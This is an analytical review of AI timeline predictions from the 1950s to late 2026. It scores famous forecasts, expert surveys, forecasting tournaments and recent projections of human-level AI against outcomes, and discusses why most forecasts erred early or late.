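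Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that there were already machines that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. Eliasmith, in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, observes that by then few people regarded the victory as the success Simon had expected, since it came from brute computation and careful tuning by chess experts. The chess prediction was easy to check, but winning at chess turned out to be a poor measure of general intelligence.

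Simon's best-known prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as handling rough surroundings and dealing with customers face to face. But comparative advantage can leave people with work even if machines can do all of it. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about jobs but not his technical claim, which was bold and wrong. His list of jobs has held up much better, since robots are still weakest at physical work in untidy places.

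### The quotation Minsky denied

The most notorious prediction of the period is probably not genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers reportedly thought this a little wishful and estimated 15 years.

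Minsky immediately wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotation, which he later called "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot his article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, suitably equipped, could explore the moon for months without instructions, but the robot could hardly get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who helped build Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place.

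Minsky recalled that in 1970 he actually held John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered. It is fairer to hold him to a prediction he did write in 1967, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. McCarthy had changed his mind too. Markoff reports in *When Is the Singularity?* (2016) that in the early 1960s McCarthy told his Pentagon funders it would take a decade. By 1977 he was saying that it would take five to 500 years, and that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins" before it needed a Manhattan Project.

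Few researchers gave dates in the years that followed. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that machines would surpass human intelligence within thirty years. Because Charles Platt had complained that enthusiasts always say this, Vinge added calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that it would, under rules that require two-hour interviews.

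| Forecaster | Target | Predicted date | Forecast distance (years) | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 50 | Clearly met in 2025 |
| Simon, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | 10 | Met in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | 20 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far cleverer than any person | By 2000 | Up to 35 | Failed |
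| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | 1992 to 1997, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | 25 to 30 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1970 (denied) | Average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | 3 to 8 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater than human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Passing the Turing test | 2029 | 30 | Short versions passed, two-hour version open |
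| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 40 | Open |

All the predictions in the table whose dates have passed were too early. This is partly because a date that is too late cannot be proved wrong until human-level AI is built, so until then any list of failed predictions will contain only those that were too early.

### The sceptics' dates

Sceptics have seldom given dates, so their predictions are hard to score. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave none in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which ridiculed Simon's timetable and argued that human skill depends on an informal, largely unconscious background that programmers cannot write down as rules. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but was impressed, and he judges its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital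 computer" when he meant a computer following explicit rules. These claims were wrong if read literally, because neural networks running on digital computers have since learned to do much of what he thought impossible. In 2007 he said "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up", five years before the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons "within the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right, since backpropagation did not become widely known until 1986. In 1961 he had suggested that good pattern recognition might need a different kind of machine, in which components work in groups and no single component has a simple function. This is a fair description of distributed representation, and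 a better guide to later developments than any of the dates in the table. He also warned that predictions about technology are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate from the past in a straight line.

Markoff, a reporter for the New York Times, predicted in 2016 that machines would probably not surpass people within his readers' lifetimes. For a thirty-year-old reader, that implies about fifty years. His reasons were that Moore's law seemed to be stalling and that biologists had no good model of intelligence for computers to simulate. The success of language models has since undermined the second reason.

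In 2017, IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Several redefined that milestone before answering.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast distance (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Matching people in the areas where they were still ahead | 12 |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Reading, and reasoning about novel situations, as fluently as people | 20 to 50 |
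| Robin Hanson, economist | As capable as the brain, by brain emulation | About 100 |
| Robin Hanson | The same, without emulation | 200 to 400 |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | As intelligent and conscious as a dog | 50 to 100 |
| Rodney Brooks | As intelligent and conscious as a human | Well over 100 |

Marcus's earliest date was 2037. Models had met most of his target by late 2026, about eleven years early, judging by their results on unfamiliar games and open theorems. He could reply that real situations are messier. Huyck and Mitchell's forecast for the Turing test was also too pessimistic, at least for short tests. Hanson's and Brooks's predictions are still open but look much less likely to be right than they did. Part of Brooks's may never be settled, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

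### Is it always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, later called MIRI, had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

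Of the 62 predictions that the paper labels expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 labelled non-expert. This is a noticeable cluster, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions lie outside it, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

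They also concluded that experts predict no differently from amateurs and that current predictions look just like the 15 that had already failed. Both conclusions have since come into doubt.

The first rests on a misread spreadsheet, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, from a research project on the future of AI. The column that supposedly separated experts from amateurs actually recorded how each prediction had been justified. Anything resting on "expert authority" counted as expert, and a researcher who gave an argument could land among the amateurs. Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec and Good appear on both sides. Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

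| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The difference is clear, though each group is small. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that the more optimistic group may know more, or that people who already expect general AI soon may be the ones who choose to work on it. The second explanation is very plausible, but it does not make their dates wrong. As of 2026, their median of 2033 looks like the better guess.

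The comparison with failed predictions suffers from a selection effect, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an imaginary set of forecasts. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2012, all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones have failed. Half of the six failures are ten-year predictions, although these make up a third of all nine predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have a shorter time between forecast and predicted date than predictions in general. If the two groups look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

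AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its distance was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distances. These results support the joke, but most of the predictions came from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show a long trend. The six from before 1980 all had distances below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (½)⁶, or 1.6%, so the pioneers were probably more optimistic than their successors.

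However, they may not have been typical of their time. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the largest group expected to wait more than fifty years. People with exciting views are more likely to publish them, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this makes the dates in public predictions too early by less than a decade. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser attributed 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. A co-founder of MIRI, which commissioned the collection, belonged to the futurist circle.

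Even a constant distance would not prove that forecasters were guessing. Suppose someone believes that each year brings a 3.4% chance of human-level AI. The chance that it has still not arrived after twenty years is

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5

To be consistent, this person should say "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. Repeating the forecast would deserve criticism only if they had learned something in the meantime that should have changed the 3.4%.

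### How connectionists have forecast

The famous failed predictions of the 1960s came mainly from symbolic AI, the approach of Simon, McCarthy and, by 1967, Minsky. Rosenblatt attached no dates to his promises for the perceptron. Good, by contrast, gave dates as early as anyone's, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be built around an artificial neural network, with groups of units much like Hebb's cell assemblies.

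Chris Eliasmith, who led the work on Spaun, predicted in 2015 that artificial minds would match an average person in about fifty years, in physical skill as well as intelligence. He argued that this wave of optimism would end differently from earlier ones because methods had become more brain-like, neuromorphic chips (hardware that imitates spiking neurons) were growing quickly, and governments and companies were spending far more than before. He assumed that the number of neurons a machine could simulate in real time would double every 18 months, or grow tenfold every five years. One chip design had reached a million neurons, so at that rate reaching the brain's 10¹¹ would take about 25 years, half his timetable. He thought his most fragile assumption was that researchers would solve the remaining problems of algorithms and of fitting the parts together.

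Eliasmith's date may still prove right, but his reasons have held up poorly. He was not convinced that ordinary backpropagation at a large enough scale would suffice, and thought critics were probably right that "mountains of data" would not either. The large advances since then have come from combining large-scale backpropagation with vast amounts of data, on conventional digital chips. He was right about the money, though much of it went to methods he doubted. He also correctly expected robots' motors and sense of touch to hold progress back.

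In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 radiologists were still in short supply, and Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He was much more cautious about general intelligence until 2023. That May he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. He now estimated 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "without much confidence".

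Two of his reasons were that he thought digital networks had advantages over brains in storing knowledge and in sharing it. He was also struck that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny. The first two reasons suggest that machines may eventually overtake people, but not when, so he must have shortened his forecast mostly because of what he saw the systems do.

Yann LeCun changed his forecast much less after seeing the same systems. He argues that language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that training on more text will not supply them. His alternative is a system that learns to predict the world from video and other sensory data. In October 2024 he said that getting it to work would take years, "if not a decade". A decade from then is about 2034, well inside Hinton's range, so the two disagree more about the method than about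 the date. In January 2022 LeCun also made an undated prediction that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His doubts about physical skill have held up far better.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, is one of the few forecasters to have given probabilities. In 2011 he put the chance of roughly human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, based on the exponential growth of computing power and data. In 2023 he still put the chance at 50% by 2028, which suggests that developments since 2011 had matched his expectations.

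Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis has moved closer to the same date. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that in October 2026 he expected artificial general intelligence in two to three years. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. Part of the difference is due to the time that passed between the two estimates. If the earlier estimate dates from January, it meant 2029 to 2031, and the new one means late 2028 to late 2029. The near end has hardly moved, while the far end has come forward by more than a year. Kanchwala quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer" but gives no reason, and adds that other outlets report different earlier figures.

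Hassabis has set a demanding target, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model that proves a famous theorem today has been trained on a century of mathematics that may help. In Hassabis's test, a model would have no access to work after 1911 and far less text to learn from.

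## Surveys, forecasting panels and models, and how they scored

Unlike public predictions, a survey includes dates from researchers who would never have volunteered one. Asking the same question every few years can show whether opinion across the field has changed.

### Polls from 1972 to 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarises earlier polls before reporting its own. In one, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. The answers were one for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper prints these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, the median answer is fifty years, or 2022. Those who expected human-level machines by 1992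 were wrong, and those who expected to wait more than fifty years were right.

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 23 (19%) said within fifty years, 50 said in more than fifty years, and 50 said never. In another vote, 51 of 110 people (46%) thought that within fifty years researchers would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Many apparently expected this understanding to come well before a machine that could do everything a mind does.

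Two small polls followed at conferences on general AI. In 2009, 21 participants gave machines an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011, 35 participants gave 2050 as the date for human-level machine intelligence. The Turing test forecast looks about fifteen years too late, if GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations counts as passing.

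Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people for their own survey in 2012 and 2013, and got 170 replies. The recipients were participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The survey asked about HLMI in their looser sense, which covers only most professions. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The most-cited authors put the 50% date later, at 2050. The mean 50% date for the whole group was 2081, much later than the median, because a few people chose dates centuries away.

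Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most. Forty per cent of respondents picked artificial neural networks and 29% picked whole brain emulation. None of the most-cited authors chose emulation, compared with 46% of those from the general AI conferences. But respondents' choice of approach had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

### The AI Impacts series

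AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest and longest series of such surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about HLMI in the strict sense, which covers every task. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks.

| Year | Respondents | Target | Median date | Forecast distance (years) |
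|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 | Adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2009 | 21 | Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |

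The dates in the last three rows come from a curve that combines the respondents' forecasts, rather than from the median answer. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, combines the curves, and finds the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining require judgement calls. These can change the resulting date a great deal. When the 2016 survey asked about full automation of labour, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance within 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but the combined curve gave 122 years.

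Critics have often accused the surveys of attracting people who worry about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of this criticism well. In 2023 the project wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Fifteen per cent replied, which is normal for a survey of this size, and only about a tenth of them had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. But a representative group of researchers are not necessarily good forecasters. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates, and Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give a similar warning.

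### Thirteen years in one

Between 2016 and 2022 the median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, so the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 38. This is roughly how the forecasts of a group with a settled expectation should behave, and it doesn't fit the joke that human-level AI always stays the same distance away. Over the next year, the median date moved 13 years earlier.

The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the 2022 survey closed, followed by GPT-4 the next spring. AI Impacts reports that the dates for most narrower milestones also moved earlier in 2023. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two conferences to six publication venues and had nearly four times as many respondents, so a different mix of researchers could account for some of the shift. But the questions were almost identical, and the 2022 respondents had plainly underestimated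 how far AI had already come. They expected five of the things that ChatGPT could do to take between four and ten years. Part of the 13-year drop therefore corrected forecasts that were already out of date in 2022.

In the same surveys, the forecast dates for the full automation of labour were 2138, then 2164, then 2116, which were 122, 142 and 93 years away at the time. The last date is 69 years after the one for HLMI, although machines that can do every task can also do every job. AI Impacts assigns most of its questions at random, so the people asked about HLMI and those asked about full automation should have been similar.

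The preceding questions are a more likely cause of the gap. Respondents reach the question about full automation at the end of a list of particular occupations, including their own, AI researcher. After trying to imagine a machine in each of these jobs, they will probably think of the hardest one. A respondent asked about "every task" gets no such prompt and may picture an average task instead. If so, the later date is based on more careful thought about obstacles, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, since people are also bad at imagining how an obstacle might be overcome. The gap is good evidence that many respondents had no firm view about either date until AI Impacts asked for one.

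AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Essays, poker and Angry Birds

None of the forecast dates for HLMI has arrived, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones, and Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored some of these in 2023. The results for the 2016 survey looked excellent. Of the 32 milestones, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI could write a good high school history essay in 2023, the year the researchers had expected.

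The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the researchers surveyed expected this in 2027. The order in which they expected AI to master tasks also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

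The earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023, and the absence of late ones tells us little about the forecasts. The eight milestones that came earlier than their 90% ranges are better evidence that the forecast dates were too late, because well-judged ranges would seldom miss so often on the early side.

Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds right instead of forecasting a date: a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a moderate one, and fifty for a hard one. This happened to work in 2016, but by 2022 the moderate tasks were only months away or already done, so the same intervals were much too long. He tested the idea by comparing the two surveys, which were six years apart. The forecast dates should have stayed the same if researchers had dates in mind, and moved by six years if they had intervals in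 mind. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

Mathematics was a large exception. In 2016 researchers expected that by 2066 AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and in 2022 they expected it by 2037. The later forecast was much closer, but still about a decade too late.

### Forecasts one to four years ahead

AI experts may be poor forecasters, so several projects have turned to people with good forecasting records. Superforecasters, for example, have predicted geopolitical events unusually accurately over many questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 of them and 80 subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad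 by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the experts were closer, so the superforecasters' skill at predicting geopolitical events did not help them on this question.

The forecasting website Metaculus, which gives more weight to users who have been right before, has a somewhat better record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's scores with those of a simple formula, Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far:

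chance = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (times it could have happened + 2)

Metaculus beat this formula by 1.25 points on questions in general and by 0.88 points on questions about AI. So its AI forecasts added information, but only about 70% as much as its forecasts in general.

Forecasters were most accurate in a survey of predictions for 2025, which Epoch AI reviewed with two partner groups. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and followed AI closely. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

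| Question | Score when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
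| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts are mostly good, with errors in both directions. However, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already above the median score that earlier respondents had forecast for a year later. The 40% forecast was accurate in large part because of respondents who answered after seeing o3's result.

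The largest error was on revenue. Part of it came from the starting figure, which was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was really about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many participants expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives about $19 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

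The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule of thumb would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen.

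In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He had expected 97% in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models scored 53% at the end of 2025. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

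Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if the trend holds, it will next double to 8%, not rise to 6%.

Since no score can exceed 100%, a common refinement is to follow the odds, the number of problems solved for each problem missed. The best FrontierMath score was 2% late in 2024, which is odds of 0.02, and 40.7% a year later, which is odds of 0.69. The odds had grown about 34-fold. Nine more months at this rate would give

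0.69 × 34^0.75 ≈ 9.7

or about 91%, very close to the 94% that models actually reached. A straight line would have given 70%. But o3 raised the record to 24% in December 2024, and starting from that score instead of 2% the same calculation gives only 55%. A few weeks' difference in the starting point thus changes the forecast by 36 percentage points. Forecasters who trust trends can still be badly wrong if they choose the wrong stretch of data.

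Some changes came no faster than people expected. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year may turn out too high.

### A Millennium problem, 28 years early

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey the median AI researcher expected an AI to solve a long-unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that the AI seems to have succeeded, though formal validation could take several years. By October,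 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

| Forecast | Target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2037 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | A long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
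| Todd | AI solves such a problem | 7% by December 2027 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the panel's 60% for 2040. For 2030, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem. Spread evenly over five years, 20% comes to a little over 4% a year:

1 − 0.8^(1/5) ≈ 0.044

If the two questions are about the same kind of problem, the panel put the chance of what happened within a year or so at about one in 23. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so this alone would not discredit the panel. But results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the length of tasks all surprised forecasters in the same direction. These surprises are not independent, because the same few models caused all of them, but together they still point to a shared mistake.

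Todd explains that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. This was reasonable to believe in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the proofs. He did so in July of that year, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The researchers' date of 2054 is also exactly thirty years after the survey, the interval Platt had noticed people choosing when they have no reason to choose another.

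### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

The boldest current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over its own development within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

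They changed their minds mainly because of a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. If the causes multiply, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In the group's own model of AI progress, the chance of an AI speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

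They then estimated the new date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the gains in productivity that researchers themselves report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

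These results agree well, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence, because most of them start from one company's recent record. The last method is also weak when an event had a very low probability under the model, because the model may be wrong and the few runs that match the event can be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong somewhere but could not establish where. They also say that they wrote the update quickly and that it may contain errors.

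Other forecasts are much later, partly because their targets differ. The harder of two popular Metaculus questions is about a system that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and pass a Turing test. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users' expected wait has fallen from about fifty years to about five, counting from 2025.

| Forecast | Target | Central estimate |
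|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company prefers AI to all its human researchers | 2027 |
| The same | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, by early 2026 | Expert questions, programming, Lego and a Turing test | About 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 |
| LEAP panel, June 2026 | Human-level AI | 2050 |

The first row and the last two could all be right, since machines might take over AI research in 2027 and still need twenty years to learn a physical trade such as plumbing. But anyone who accepts all three would have to explain why a huge supply of tireless artificial researchers could not solve robotics sooner, as the AI Futures Project thinks they would. The LEAP panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and the METR report, so its next date for human-level AI will be more informative. By then,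 opinion outside the panel had already shifted. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Definitions don't account for all the disagreement. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Not every figure from the panel is safe to use for comparison. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* reported that its experts gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outdoes every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer, but one reader objected in detail that it had misreported the answers to this question.

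### Do slow short-range forecasts mean slow long-range ones?

Experts' forecasts of human-level AI were not too long by the same factor as their forecast for mathematics. The researchers of 2024 expected to wait thirty years for a Millennium problem and apparently waited less than two, so their estimate was too long by a factor of more than 15. The 2023 forecast put HLMI 24 years away. Dividing this by 15 gives a date in 2025, but no machine in 2025 could do every task better than people.

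HLMI depends on the last task that machines master. Someone who expects them to match the best mathematicians in 2054, novelists in 2035 and plumbers in 2060 therefore expects HLMI in 2060. The proofs of 2026 bring the date for mathematics forward by 28 years but leave the date for plumbing unchanged. They should change the forecasts of people who thought that original ideas would be the final obstacle, but matter much less to people who thought it would be manual work. The milestones support this distinction. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans in about 2021, and two years after that date none could.

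Accuracy over one year has also provided little evidence of who is right over twenty. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on the questions for 2025. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference was within chance. Cotra, whose 2020 report used estimates of the brain's computation to put transformative AI around 2050, finished third out of 421. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no strong relation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-range risks from AI. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether a high score means that a machine can do a job.

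Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes them seem to underestimate progress more than they do, because a forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Todd, for example, wrote in October 2026 about forecasts for the end of December. The same bias applies on a larger scale to the whole period up to 2030. It cannot explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it is a reason not to judge forecasters by their early surprises.

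A weaker version of the inference is sound. Many long-range forecasts assumed a speed of progress, and if that speed proves too low, the forecast date should move earlier. Todd tended to expect the trend to fall back to its old rate, which made a one-year forecast too low and would make a twenty-year forecast too late. The METR report matters more here than any benchmark because it measures whether AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI. If it is, the effect should eventually reach tasks that no benchmark covers, including physical ones, though nobody has yet measured how long that takes.

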